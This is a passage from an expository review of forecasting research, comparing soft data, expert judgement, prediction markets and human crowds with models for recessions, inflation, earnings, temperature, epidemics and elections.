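| 3 months | 0.531 | 0.682 | 0.653 |
| 6 months | 0.478 | 0.517 | 0.559 |
| 12 months | 0.315 | 0.334 | 0.382 |

Adding nine soft series to a large set of hard data improved the score at every horizon. The result at 12 months is less certain, because the combined model balanced missed recessions and false alarms worse than either model alone at the 25 per cent threshold.

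Most of the short-term improvement came from the Michigan survey of households. Without it, the combined model did no better than hard data alone at one and six months, whereas removing any one of the text measures made little difference. This seems to conflict with the Belgian finding that consumer confidence hardly matters, possibly because predicting a recession is a different task from estimating a quarter's growth, and because the Michigan questions include one about unemployment. Basselier and colleagues cite earlier work in which households' unemployment expectations were more useful for nowcasting than the headline confidence index.

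### Early warning or new information?

The San Francisco researchers also repeated the test with hard data that forecasters did not yet have. One version added the figures released over the following month, and another used today's fully revised figures. The table shows how much the soft data improved the score in each case.

| Hard data used | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
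| Available at the time | +0.158 | +0.122 | +0.081 | +0.067 |
| Including the next month's releases | +0.029 | +0.039 | +0.003 | −0.040 |
| Fully revised | +0.030 | +0.068 | +0.006 | −0.150 |

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues conclude that soft data help both because they arrive early and because they contain separate information. The table supports the first reason much more strongly, because one extra month of releases removed about four fifths of the improvement at the one-month horizon and nearly all of it at six months.

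In the scores behind this table, the combined model's one-month score fell from 0.768 to 0.692 when it used the more complete hard data. Better data shouldn't make a forecast worse, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. The 43 recession months at the six-month horizon come from only three recessions, and no model could have predicted the one caused by Covid-19.

The soft data also added less when the hard-data model made better use of the official figures, though they still helped. When the researchers included squared terms, so that extreme readings could count for more, the improvement at one month fell from 0.158 to 0.036. With another way of allowing for extreme readings, it fell to 0.094.

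### The gloom of 2025

The combined model's estimate can differ widely from the average of the estimates from hard and soft data alone. In September 2007, three months before the economy peaked, the hard-data model put the chance of a recession within six months at 21 per cent and the soft-data model put it at 25 per cent, but the combined model put it at 88 per cent. In July 2022, the soft-data model reached 61 per cent while the hard-data model was close to zero. The combined model stayed at 13 per cent, and no recession followed.

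The combined model was less successful in the spring of 2025. Sentiment had worsened again amid uncertainty about trade policy, while economic activity held up. This time one kind of hard data also pointed towards a recession. Short-term interest rates had been above long-term ones for most of 2024, which has often happened before recessions. The combined model's estimate of the probability of a recession rose to 47 per cent in April 2025 and was still 45 per cent in May, but no recession followed.

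The April 2025 forecast gave a 47 per cent probability of recession, which left no recession slightly more likely, and one miss is little evidence about calibration. Its squared error, which the Brier score averages, was 0.22, so a forecast of zero would have scored only 0.22 better. In September 2007, the combined model's squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.62 for hard data alone. Catching one recession early can therefore make up for a few false alarms like the one in April 2025, but gloomy surveys also produced long runs of false alarms in 2003, 2011 and 2022. In those cases the hard data kept the combined forecast low.

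### Judgement against inflation models

Inflation forecasts are the best-known case of human judgement beating economic models. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) compared four ways of forecasting American inflation. One used only past inflation, another added measures of economic activity, a third used interest rates, and the fourth used people's forecasts from surveys. The survey forecasts were the most accurate, and combining them with the models brought little improvement.

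Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran a larger comparison and also found that judgemental forecasts were more accurate than the models, often by a wide margin. They then built a simple forecast from two numbers in the survey, its estimate of inflation in the current quarter and its long-run forecast. If the survey puts inflation at 4 per cent now and 2 per cent in the long run, the simple forecast might fall by a quarter of a point each quarter for two years. The simple forecast was about as accurate as the survey's own forecasts for the quarters in between.

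Much of the experts' advantage therefore comes from knowing where inflation is now and where it will settle, rather than from predicting the path between. Both estimates come from judgement, but a model can easily use them. The starting point matters because errors in it carry forward. If a model gets the current quarter's annualised inflation rate wrong by 2 percentage points and the next three quarters right, its forecast for the whole year is still off by half a point. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) calls an estimate of current conditions a crucial step because later projections start from it. During the quarter, forecasters can follow petrol prices and news of tax changes, which a model using only data from past quarters would miss.

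Central-bank staff also combine models with judgement, and may do so better than private forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas describes research by Christina and David Romer in which the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts had much lower squared errors than private ones in earlier periods. This comparison is between two groups of experts, so it doesn't show how much the staff's judgement added to their models.

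The average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters can be improved, because the economists on the panel tend to stick to their previous forecasts when news arrives. According to *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* (2026), published by the Bank of Canada, this rigidity is close to zero for quarters that have already ended but rises to 0.81 for those more than two quarters ahead. A model that corrects for it halved the mean squared error of the survey's nowcasts, which makes the typical error about 29 per cent smaller. The model needs the economists' answers as its starting point to achieve this.

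### Kalshi against economists and futures

Market prices can change at any moment, so they can reflect news that arrives between rounds of a survey of economists. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, tested the prediction market Kalshi, where people trade contracts on inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The contracts cover a series of thresholds, so their prices imply a probability for each range of outcomes. If "above 4 per cent" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25 per cent" costs 22 cents, the implied chance of a result between them is 18 per cent.

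The researchers took the mean, the median and the most likely value from these probabilities on the day of each release. They compared these forecasts with Bloomberg's survey of economists for the economic figures, and with interest-rate futures for the Federal Reserve's decisions. The table gives the average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Forecast of | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi most likely value |
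|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For consumer price inflation, the median and the most likely value of the Kalshi forecast beat Bloomberg's economists at the 10 per cent significance level, and the mean had a lower RMSE than theirs at the 5 per cent level. None of the differences for unemployment or for inflation without food and energy was significant. Three indicators, three versions of the Kalshi forecast and two measures of error gave 18 comparisons with Bloomberg, of which three were significant at the 10 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about two, although the 18 comparisons are not independent.

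Diercks and colleagues say these comparisons start in 2022 but don't give the number of releases behind them. Kalshi's contracts on annual inflation began in November 2022, so there can't be many more than 40. The paper's samples of 94 to 113 observations come from a separate analysis of how interest-rate expectations react to news.

Kalshi's perfect record on interest rates overstates its advantage over futures. A futures price reflects the average rate that traders expect. If they see a 90 per cent chance of no change and a 10 per cent chance of a quarter-point cut, the rate implied by futures will be 0.025 points too low when nothing happens, while the most likely value will be exactly right. Kalshi's own mean was no more accurate than the futures and had a higher RMSE. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference to a single meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi traders correctly thought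 a half-point cut more likely than a quarter-point one. Because the difference depends on that one meeting, it deserves little confidence, even though it is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Kalshi's traders can also read the Bloomberg survey before they trade, so we should expect their forecasts to be at least slightly more accurate than the survey. The study doesn't combine the two forecasts or compare Kalshi with a nowcasting model based on official data, so it doesn't show whether Kalshi's prices add information beyond the official data and the economists' forecasts combined. Kalshi's clearest advantage is that it provides daily probabilities for figures such as GDP growth and unemployment, which no other market does.

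### Company earnings

Researchers have tested more directly what one crowd adds to another in forecasting company earnings. The usual forecast is the average of Wall Street analysts' forecasts, made by people who have already studied the company's accounts. *The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts* (Russell Jame and three colleagues, 2016) examined 51,012 forecasts by more than 3,000 contributors to Estimize, the website whose experiment on hiding the consensus was mentioned earlier. The Estimize forecasts helped to predict earnings even after allowing for the analysts' forecasts. They helped more when more people had contributed, as expected if averaging was removing noise.

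Part of this contribution may come from correcting analysts' known tendency to set their last forecasts slightly too low. Suppose a company usually earns 2 cents per share more than analysts predict. Anyone who adds a cent to their average will usually be closer to the truth without knowing anything about the company. The same bias makes it hard to interpret Da and Huang's later finding that Estimize's average beat Wall Street's 64 per cent of the time. A stricter test would first correct the analysts' forecasts for their past bias and then check whether Estimize still improves them.

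The analysts have also reacted to the competition. In 2022 Jame and two of the same colleagues reported that after Estimize started covering a company, analysts' forecasts for it became much less biased but only slightly more accurate, compared with forecasts for similar companies that Estimize didn't cover. If Estimize led analysts to correct their bias, its forecasts would add less to theirs in a later comparison, even though the crowd had caused the improvement.

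## Do crowds add to weather and epidemic models?

Weather services and epidemiologists publish frequent forecasts from many competing models, and the outcomes are known within days or weeks. Researchers can therefore test a crowd against a combination of the best models, which most of the economic studies did not do. A temperature market did slightly better than such a combination. The results for epidemics are mixed. Small groups of volunteers improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases, but a betting market on influenza added almost nothing to the official combination of models.

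### How accurate are temperature markets?

At 10 a.m. Eastern time each day, Kalshi opens contracts on the next day's high temperature in several American cities. Each contract covers a narrow range, such as 82–83°F. Crosier studied 7,590 city-days across seven cities, up to August 2026.

To get a temperature forecast from the prices, Crosier multiplied the middle of each range by its price and added up the results. Suppose the contracts for 80–81, 82–83, 84–85 and 86–87°F cost 10, 30, 40 and 20 cents. The forecast is then 0.1 × 80.5 + 0.3 × 82.5 + 0.4 × 84.5 + 0.2 × 86.5, or 83.9°F. The lowest and highest contracts have no outer limit, so Crosier had to assume how quickly the probabilities fall off there. The median doesn't depend on this assumption, and using it instead gave nearly the same results.

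Crosier compared the market with six public forecasts. The most accurate of the six was the National Blend of Models, in which the US National Weather Service combines and calibrates the output of many weather models. On the morning before the target day, its RMSE was 2.70°F, compared with 2.44°F for the market. The table shows how much lower the market's RMSE was than that of several competing forecasts.

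| Market compared with | Morning before | Evening before | Morning of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Blend of Models | 9.8% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Official forecast, edited by meteorologists | 13.9% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| European model, corrected for bias | 26.4% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Weighted combination of all six | 3.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

Anyone at the time could have made the weighted combination in the last row, because Crosier fitted its weights out of sample. The combination removed between half and three quarters of the market's lead over the National Blend, so most of the market's advantage came from pooling published forecasts well, and less from information that those forecasts lacked. A plain average of the six forecasts did slightly better still on the morning before, cutting the market's lead to 2.1 per cent. On the morning of the day, the market's 3.0 per cent lead over the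 weighted combination was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

A forecast that is only slightly more accurate than another can still deserve much more weight. The formula for combining two unbiased forecasts always gives the more accurate one more than half the weight. If the errors of the market and the combination had a correlation of 0.95, the market would get about 80 per cent of the weight on the morning before. But averaging the two with these weights would be hardly more accurate than using the market alone, because both forecasts would nearly always miss in the same direction.

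Some of the remaining 3 or 4 per cent may also come from public information. LAMP, one of the six forecasts, uses live weather-station readings and comes out every hour, but the archive Crosier used keeps only four of its 24 daily versions. The version in the combination was two hours old in the morning comparison and four hours old in the evening one, while traders could look up the latest. The market's lead over the combination was largest in the evening, when the combination's version of LAMP was oldest. Traders may also have used commercial forecasts or their own models.

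### Cold fronts and Miami

The market was more accurate than the National Blend in every city except Miami. Its lead was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when the main difficulty is predicting when a cold front will arrive. Miami lies under tropical air for most of the year and cold fronts rarely reach it. The National Blend's RMSE there on the morning before was only 1.6°F, compared with 2.6 to 3.5°F in the other cities. Miami's traders stayed within 2°F of the National Blend on 98 per cent of days.

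The market's advantage was also larger in the months when the National Blend was less accurate. From November to June, when the Blend's typical error was 3°F or more, the market's RMSE was 10 to 16 per cent lower. From July to October, when the Blend's error was about 2°F, the market's RMSE was only 1 to 4 per cent lower. These figures compare the market with the National Blend alone, so they may partly reflect where pooling several forecasts helps most.

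Crosier also measured how far each forecast moved towards the other. For every degree the market was above the National Blend, the next update raised the National Blend by 0.042 degrees on average. For every degree an update changed the National Blend, the market moved by 0.037 degrees. These responses are nearly equal, but the two forecasts typically differed by 1.49 degrees, while a typical update changed the National Blend by only 0.43 degrees. Crosier therefore finds that the National Blend moved about four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it.

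By its final update, the National Blend's forecast had moved towards the market's, closing about 15 per cent of the gap between them. It closed about 25 per cent in Miami, the highest share of any city, even though the market was no more accurate than the Blend there.

### A second exchange

Patrick Brown (2026), in *Prediction markets might already be the best source for today's weather forecast*, compared temperature contracts on another exchange, ForecastEx, with LAMP across 24 cities and 501 city-days in March and April. The market's average absolute error was 1.95°F, 25 per cent lower than LAMP's 2.61°F. About 24 hours before the end of the day, the two errors were roughly equal. In the last six hours the market's error was 55 per cent lower, but by then the day's high has usually occurred and traders can look it up.

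Brown published these results through Interactive Brokers, which is affiliated with the exchange and has a commercial interest in the results. ForecastEx ranked first of 12 sources in a later scorecard in Brown's *Fair Value Weather & Climate* (2026), with an average error of 1.35°F against 1.55°F for the next best, but the scorecard covered only seven days.

The better evidence is a working paper that Brown finished in September 2026, covering 20 forecast products and 24 locations over seven months. According to Crosier, it found that the market outperformed each individual product, and outperformed a bias-corrected combination by a much smaller margin. Two exchanges with different rules therefore show the same pattern.

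### Betting on influenza and measles

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has coordinated influenza forecasts since 2013. In the 2024–25 season, about 30 academic and industry teams submitted forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. The CDC combined them into the FluSight ensemble without weighting the teams by past accuracy, as *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains.

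Dudley and Magdaleno compared this ensemble with 16 Polymarket markets on the cumulative rate of influenza hospitalisations between January and May 2026. The markets were less accurate than the ensemble on all three scores and ranked roughly in the bottom quarter among the individual models.

Dudley and Magdaleno then searched for the best mix of the market and the ensemble. The market's best weight was zero under both the Brier score and the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct range. Under the third score, which also gives credit for probability placed close to the correct range, the market's best weight was 18 per cent. That mix improved the ensemble's score from 1.885 to 1.873, or by 0.6 per cent. An improvement this small could easily be luck, especially since they chose the weight on the same 16 markets they used to measure the improvement.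 But 16 markets are also too few to rule out a modest contribution.

Traders also put money on outcomes that could no longer happen. A cumulative rate cannot fall, so if the CDC has already reported 40 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, a contract on a final figure of 30 to 35 is worthless. In the first influenza market, such contracts made up 7.8 per cent of the total probability. That share fell to 2.5 per cent a week later and to about 1 per cent by the fifth week of the year, but never reached zero.

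In a busy market, someone would sell these contracts until their price was close to zero, but in a small market the profit may be too small to justify the effort. If an impossible outcome trades at 1 cent, a trader who sells it has to tie up 99 cents until the market closes to earn that cent, before any fees.

The probability placed on impossible outcomes explains little of the market's poor accuracy. Setting it to zero and scaling up the rest would improve the log score by about 0.08 in the first market, but by only 0.01 when impossible outcomes hold 1 per cent of the probability. The market's average log score was 0.243, so most of its error after the first weeks came from misjudging outcomes that were still possible.

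For measles, no ensemble like FluSight exists, so Dudley and Magdaleno compared the market with an ARIMA model of past case counts. The model beat the market on every score in each month from January to April 2026, even though traders had access to the same case counts and to news. Its log scores were about 34 per cent better on average. But Dudley and Magdaleno tested a combination of market and model forecasts only for influenza, so the measles market may still have contained some information that the model lacked.

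### Drawing the influenza season by hand

Earlier studies asked people for forecasts directly and got better results. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) describes Epicast, a website where volunteers saw the curve for the current influenza season so far, along with curves from past seasons, and drew the rest of the current curve. The curves showed the percentage of patients with flu-like symptoms, for the whole United States and for ten regions. Volunteers could not see each other's drawings, and the crowd forecast was the median of the drawings. In the 2014–15 season 48 people took part, with an average of 16 a week, and in 2015–16 23 people took part, with an average of 12 a week.

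Farrow and colleagues compared the crowd with two statistical systems in each season, four in all. In each comparison, the crowd's forecasts for one to four weeks ahead were closer to the truth more than half of the time. Three of these four results were statistically significant, but the test treated successive weeks as independent, which makes it find significance too easily. The crowd was one of two winners of the CDC's contest in the first season and one of three in the second.

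The volunteers did less well at forecasting the week and height of the season's peak. Their median forecast was about as close to the truth as the statistical systems' predictions, but the systems nearly always gave better probabilities. This may be partly because Farrow and colleagues calculated the crowd's probabilities from the spread of the curves the volunteers drew, and people who all draw similar curves may still be very unsure.

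In a similar exercise in 2014 and 2015, 12 experts forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to most of the Americas. Even one week ahead, fewer than a third of the crowd's forecasts were within 10 per cent of the true number of cases. The experts had no past seasons to look at, and official counts arrived late and irregularly. The crowd ranked in the top quarter of entries to that contest but did not win a prize.

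### COVID-19 cases and deaths

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021. Only 32 people took part, just over half of them self-described experts, and a typical forecast combined six people's answers. The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of an ensemble of about five models from other teams.

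They used the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts stated as ranges. The score rises when a range is too wide or misses the outcome. The table gives the crowd's score divided by the ensemble's for forecasts two weeks ahead, so a figure below 1 means the crowd did better. The table includes a later British study, which scored the same forecasts in two ways.

| Study and type of error | Cases | Deaths |
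|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, number of people | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, number of people | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, proportional error | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Germany and Poland, the crowd was better at forecasting cases and worse at forecasting deaths. Adding its forecasts to the ensemble of other models improved the ensemble's case forecasts at every horizon from one to four weeks, but mostly made its death forecasts worse.

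Adding a simple model of deaths to the ensemble, which took the median of its members, improved the death forecasts at every horizon, while adding the crowd did not. The model predicted deaths as a fraction of earlier reported cases. On its own it was nearly as inaccurate as the crowd, with a relative score of 1.22, so two forecasts with almost the same accuracy can differ in whether they improve an ensemble.

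Cases and deaths likely differ because most people who will die in the next two weeks have already been infected. A formula can therefore estimate deaths from recent cases and the usual delay before death. Future cases depend more on new rules and on how people behave, which volunteers can read about before the effects appear in the data.

The volunteers did not predict turning points, but they reacted to them quickly. Neither they nor the models predicted that German cases would begin to fall in November 2020, but the volunteers adjusted their forecasts fastest and the ensemble slowest. The volunteers may have known that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and changed its testing rules on 11 November. They were also quickest to adjust in Poland. For deaths, however, the ensemble captured Poland's December peak well and the volunteers did not.

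The volunteers were also much too confident. Two weeks ahead, the ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of case counts contained only 55 per cent. Four weeks ahead, they contained 38 per cent. An analyst could widen the ranges before using them, as Bosse and colleagues suggest.

### A less clear result in Britain

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the exercise over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. This time 90 people took part, with a median of 17 per week, after the researchers offered small prizes and published a leaderboard. Most submitted forecasts only once.

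Whether the crowd did better or worse than the ensemble depended on how errors were measured. British cases peaked on 17 July, and both the crowd and the models then forecast far too many cases. When errors are measured in numbers of people, those few weeks dominate the average. The ensemble usually forecast fewer cases than the crowd, so it overshot less and scored better. Measuring errors proportionally gives more weight to the earlier weeks, when cases were rising and forecasts were too low, which favoured the crowd. A hospital manager worried about running out of beds might reasonably choose a different score from a researcher studying how fast the virus spreads.

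The study can't show whether the crowd added information, because the ensemble already included the crowd's forecasts. The ensemble typically had nine or ten members, so this overlap probably made the difference between the crowd and the ensemble look smaller than it was.

The researchers also asked some participants to forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and used a model to convert their answers into cases and deaths. The resulting case forecasts were about as good as direct ones, but the death forecasts scored about twice as badly as the ensemble's. Participants could not see how many deaths their answers implied or correct the model's assumption that the share of cases ending in death would stay constant.

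### Mixing people and models

In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues combined human forecasts with 46 computational models. They ran six monthly surveys in the first half of 2021 on two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, with 391 participants in total. In each survey, participants predicted national US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead.

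The average participant was slightly less accurate than the average model, but the combined human forecasts were about as accurate as the combined models. Mixing the two improved the case forecasts but did not reliably improve the death forecasts, as in Germany and Poland. These results come from only six case outcomes and six death outcomes, all from a period when the epidemic was mostly shrinking. They also depended on how the researchers filled in missing answers, and 71 per cent of the human forecasts were missing at the models' deadline.

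In *Chimeric Forecasting*, a later influenza study with a cleaner design, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) ran the same epidemic model with and without human forecasts during the 2023–24 season. On Metaculus, 25 people forecast the week and height of the peak in hospital admissions for ten states. The researchers extended these forecasts to the other states based on which of the ten each had resembled in the past.

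The human forecasts of the peak improved the model's predictions for more than four weeks ahead, but near the peak they made its predictions for the next one to four weeks worse. Early in a season, the model could not estimate how many people were still susceptible, so it tended to predict explosive growth. The human forecasts reduced this predicted growth, which prevented huge errors later in the season but also made the model underpredict the rapid growth just before the peak.

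This seems to contradict the Epicast results, where people were strongest at forecasting the next few weeks and weaker on the peak. The difference is probably due to the quality of the rival models. The statistical systems compared with Epicast used the shape of past seasons, while the model in the later study had only the current season's data. Four weeks before the peak, the human forecasts of its height, used on their own, scored 94 per cent better than the model's. People may have added little more than the knowledge that influenza seasons usually peak at a moderate height, which a model can learn from past data.

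People can also give a model information instead of forecasts. *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts* describes a survey that asked Americans how well they thought others were following COVID-19 measures. Adding the answers to a model improved its forecasts of national cases one to three weeks ahead. A survey can detect a change in behaviour sooner than case counts, which reflect it only after a delay.

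### Why did traders do better on temperature than on influenza?

The strength of the models alone can't explain the contrast between the weather and epidemic results. Weather models are very good, yet the temperature market beat a combination of them, while the measles market lost to a simple extrapolation of past cases. Model strength may still explain why crowds compared better with models in some epidemic studies than in others. The ensemble in Germany and Poland had about five models of a new disease, whereas the CDC has dozens of teams and more than ten years of experience with influenza.

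The evidence that thin trading matters is better. The influenza markets had only $15,000 to $25,000 of trading in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 presidential election. Crosier's main results leave out 14 per cent of observations, mostly from before 2025, because they had too few usable prices or too wide a gap between buying and selling prices. Including them reduces the market's lead over the combined public forecasts from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent, from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent and from 3.0 to 0.7 per cent. Since so few observations had this effect, the market was probably less accurate than the combined forecasts when trading was thin. The weather was only slightly harder to forecast on those days. But traders in the early years may also have been less experienced, so this does not isolate the effect of the amount of money traded.

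A crowd can also be useful with few people and little money. The volunteers in Germany and Poland improved the case forecasts with about six answers at a time and no betting. Many of them worked in epidemiology or statistics, which suggests that expertise could make up for small numbers.

Direct comparisons of experts and other volunteers only weakly support this idea. In the British study, the experts' combined forecasts were slightly better for cases, but for deaths the result depended on the type of error. Combining both groups gave better forecasts than either group alone. Farrow and colleagues found that experts were slightly more accurate on average. Ordinary volunteers can also forecast disease. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) had 562 volunteers answer 61 questions about 19 diseases. The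 crowd forecasts were well calibrated and more accurate than any individual's, but the comparison did not include statistical models.

Temperature traders have two other advantages. They learn the outcome every day, so they can correct mistakes quickly, while influenza traders had only 16 outcomes in their first season. They can also look up public forecasts of almost exactly the number they are betting on. The FluSight teams forecast new hospital admissions each week, but Polymarket's contracts paid out on a cumulative rate from a different surveillance system. Influenza traders who wanted to copy the FluSight ensemble would first have had to convert its forecasts, as Dudley and Magdaleno did for their comparison.

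The temperature market has the advantage over the influenza market in money, expertise, experience and easy access to the models' forecasts, so comparing the two can't show how much each advantage matters. Researchers could separate money from expertise by putting the same influenza questions to traders and to a prediction poll of epidemiologists, then testing how much each group's forecasts improve the FluSight ensemble, but none of these studies did this.

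## Do markets and voters' expectations add to polls?

Statistical election models rely mainly on polls of how people intend to vote. Many also use economic conditions, the president's approval rating and past results. Voting intentions count as hard data here because respondents report their own plans rather than predict the winner. Election market prices and surveys that ask people who they think will win are two crowd-based alternatives to these models.

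### Turning a poll into a forecast

A poll measures what voters would do today, and early leads usually shrink before election day. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, estimated by how much, using virtually all national US presidential polls since 1952. For each of the last 200 days before an election, they fitted this equation:

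final vote − 50 = a + b × (poll share − 50)

Both shares are the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote. The coefficient b was below 0.4 200 days before the election and about 0.8 at the end of the campaign. If a is zero and the incumbent party polls at 60 per cent, the projected vote is 54 per cent when b is 0.4 and 58 per cent when b is 0.8. In practice, a was positive in the summer, when polls tend to understate the incumbent party's support.

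A candidate's chance of winning also depends on how far off such projections usually are. If the projected vote is 52 per cent and the typical error is 3 points, the candidate has about a 75 per cent chance of winning the popular vote.

### The Iowa markets

The University of Iowa has run markets on presidential elections since 1988. In its vote-share market, a contract pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote that a candidate wins, so a price of 53 cents is a forecast of 53 per cent. Nobody can invest more than $500, and the number of active traders ranged from 155 in 1988 to 790 in 2000.

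In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), all directors of the markets, compared these prices with 964 national polls from five elections. The market was closer than the poll to the final result 74 per cent of the time. Its average error was 1.8 percentage points, against 3.4 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average error was 2.7 points for the market and 4.5 for the polls, and the market did significantly better in every election.

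Erikson and Wlezien accept that market prices were more accurate than raw polls, but they object to the comparison because traders forecast the election-day vote, while a poll measures opinion on the day of the interview. They therefore converted each day's latest polls into a projected vote, using only data from earlier elections. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

| Election | Raw polls | Iowa market | Projected polls |
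|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.55 | 3.93 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 7.06 | 5.68 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 5.32 | 1.01 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| All days | 4.46 | 2.41 | 2.13 |

The projected polls were slightly more accurate overall, but only because of the first two elections. Over the last three, the market's average error was 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the projections. When Erikson and Wlezien averaged a week of projections to reduce sampling error, their error across all five elections fell to 1.7 points, and the polls were more accurate than the market in four of the five.

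After this correction, markets no longer appear to do best at long range. The market was more accurate than the daily projection on fewer than a third of days more than 120 days before the election, but on 64 per cent of days in the last 30. It had looked good early in the campaign because it was being compared with raw polls, which are a poor forecast at that stage.

Berg and colleagues used raw polls because they wanted results that would apply where no long polling history exists, and because forecasters disagreed about the best way to adjust polls. Comparing markets with raw polls makes sense for someone deciding whether to set up a market on a new subject, but an analyst who already has an election model needs the comparison with projected polls.

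### Did the prices add information?

Erikson and Wlezien also tested whether market prices could improve the projected polls, by checking whether the final vote fell on the market's side of the projection. For example, if the market put the incumbent party at 53 per cent and the projection was 51, the party had to win more than 51. The vote fell on the market's side 58 per cent of the time for daily projections, but only 52 per cent of the time for weekly averages. Much of the market's contribution was therefore to offset odd polls, which an analyst can also do by averaging.

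These percentages combine elections with very different results. The market pointed the right way against the daily projections on 33 per cent of days in 1988 and 41 per cent in 1992, but on 77 per cent in 1996 and 79 per cent in 2000. The traders may have improved, or they may have been lucky in the later elections. In 1992 they may also have trusted a published model too much. The economist Ray Fair's model, which had a good record, predicted that George H. W. Bush would win 56 per cent of the two-party vote, and he won about 46.5 per cent.

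Iowa also runs a market on who will win the popular vote. The probabilities that Erikson and Wlezien calculated from polls were closer to the outcome than the market's prices on 87 per cent of days. But they measured the plain gap between probability and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. If a candidate truly has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected gap of 0.42, while a forecast of 100 per cent has one of only 0.30. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. With only four elections, the bolder forecast could also have been closer by luck.

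Other evidence also suggests that prices on distant events are too cautious. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, in which prices were well calibrated shortly before the outcome but too close to 50 per cent long before it. One reason is that, as in the influenza markets, betting against an overpriced long shot ties up a lot of money for a small profit. Betting against a contract that trades at 15 cents but is worth 10 has an expected return of about 6 per cent, which is hardly worth the risk if the election is a year away, whereas buying a contract at 10 cents that is worth 15 has an expected return of 50 per cent. Traders therefore correct underpriced long shots more readily than overpriced ones. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some positions, which should reduce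 the problem.

In Rothschild's study of the 2008 presidential and Senate races, bias-corrected market-based forecasts were more accurate than those of the polling website FiveThirtyEight (cited in Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012, *Forecasting Elections*).

In a follow-up, *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, Erikson and Wlezien (2012) studied elections before and after opinion polls were introduced and found that betting prices predicted far better in the years without polls. Bettors can evidently gather political information themselves, and it is most valuable when nobody publishes it. The original dispute is settled for raw polls, which are a weak benchmark. It is still unclear whether prices improve a good poll-based forecast, because the Iowa comparison has only five elections.

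### Why ask people who will win?

Pollsters sometimes ask people who they think will win, as well as how they intend to vote. Respondents answering the first question can draw on what friends, relatives and colleagues plan to do, so each answer contains information about several voters.

Rothschild and Wolfers estimated how many people's voting intentions a respondent draws on when predicting the winner. In the simplest version of their model, each person knows the intentions of m randomly chosen voters, including their own, and expects whichever candidate has a majority among them to win. The larger m is, the more closely people's expectations follow the result. The data fit an m of about 11, or the respondent and ten friends. Friends often share political views, so each adds less information than a random voter would, and the estimate in the final version of the model rises to about twenty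 friends.

Suppose a candidate has 53 per cent support and a pollster asks 38 people how they intend to vote. A majority of them will favour the candidate about 64 per cent of the time. If the pollster instead asks who will win, and each respondent knows how 11 random voters plan to vote, around 58 per cent of people will expect the candidate to win, and a majority of the 38 will say so about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,000 respondents, asking about intentions already identifies the winner 97 per cent of the time, so asking about expectations can add little. This assumes that sampling error is the only problem. Expectations may also help when a sample is unrepresentative, because supporters of one party can still know how others plan to vote.

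### The record of expectation surveys

Rothschild and Wolfers compared voters' expectations with their voting intentions using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asks the same people about both. Across 345 state results from ten presidential elections between 1952 and 2008, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 81 per cent of the time, and the candidate most intended to vote for won 69 per cent of the time. When the two measures disagreed, the expectation was right in 60 of 77 cases, according to the paper's introduction (a later passage gives figures that imply 58 of 76).

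They also used both questions to forecast vote shares, after correcting each for sampling error and for the survey's bias towards Democrats. The RMSE was 6.0 percentage points for expectations and 7.6 for intentions. The best combination put 90 per cent of the weight on expectations, and intentions added no significant information in an encompassing test.

The average state sample in this test had only 38 people, so the result shows that expectations are more useful than intentions from the same tiny sample, but not that they would improve a model built on thousands of interviews. When Rothschild and Wolfers applied their method to the 2008 election, which they had held back for testing, expectations had an RMSE of 8.5 points, against 9.4 for intentions, a difference that could be due to chance.

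They then collected polls from several countries, most with around 1,000 respondents. The table shows how often each question picked the winner.

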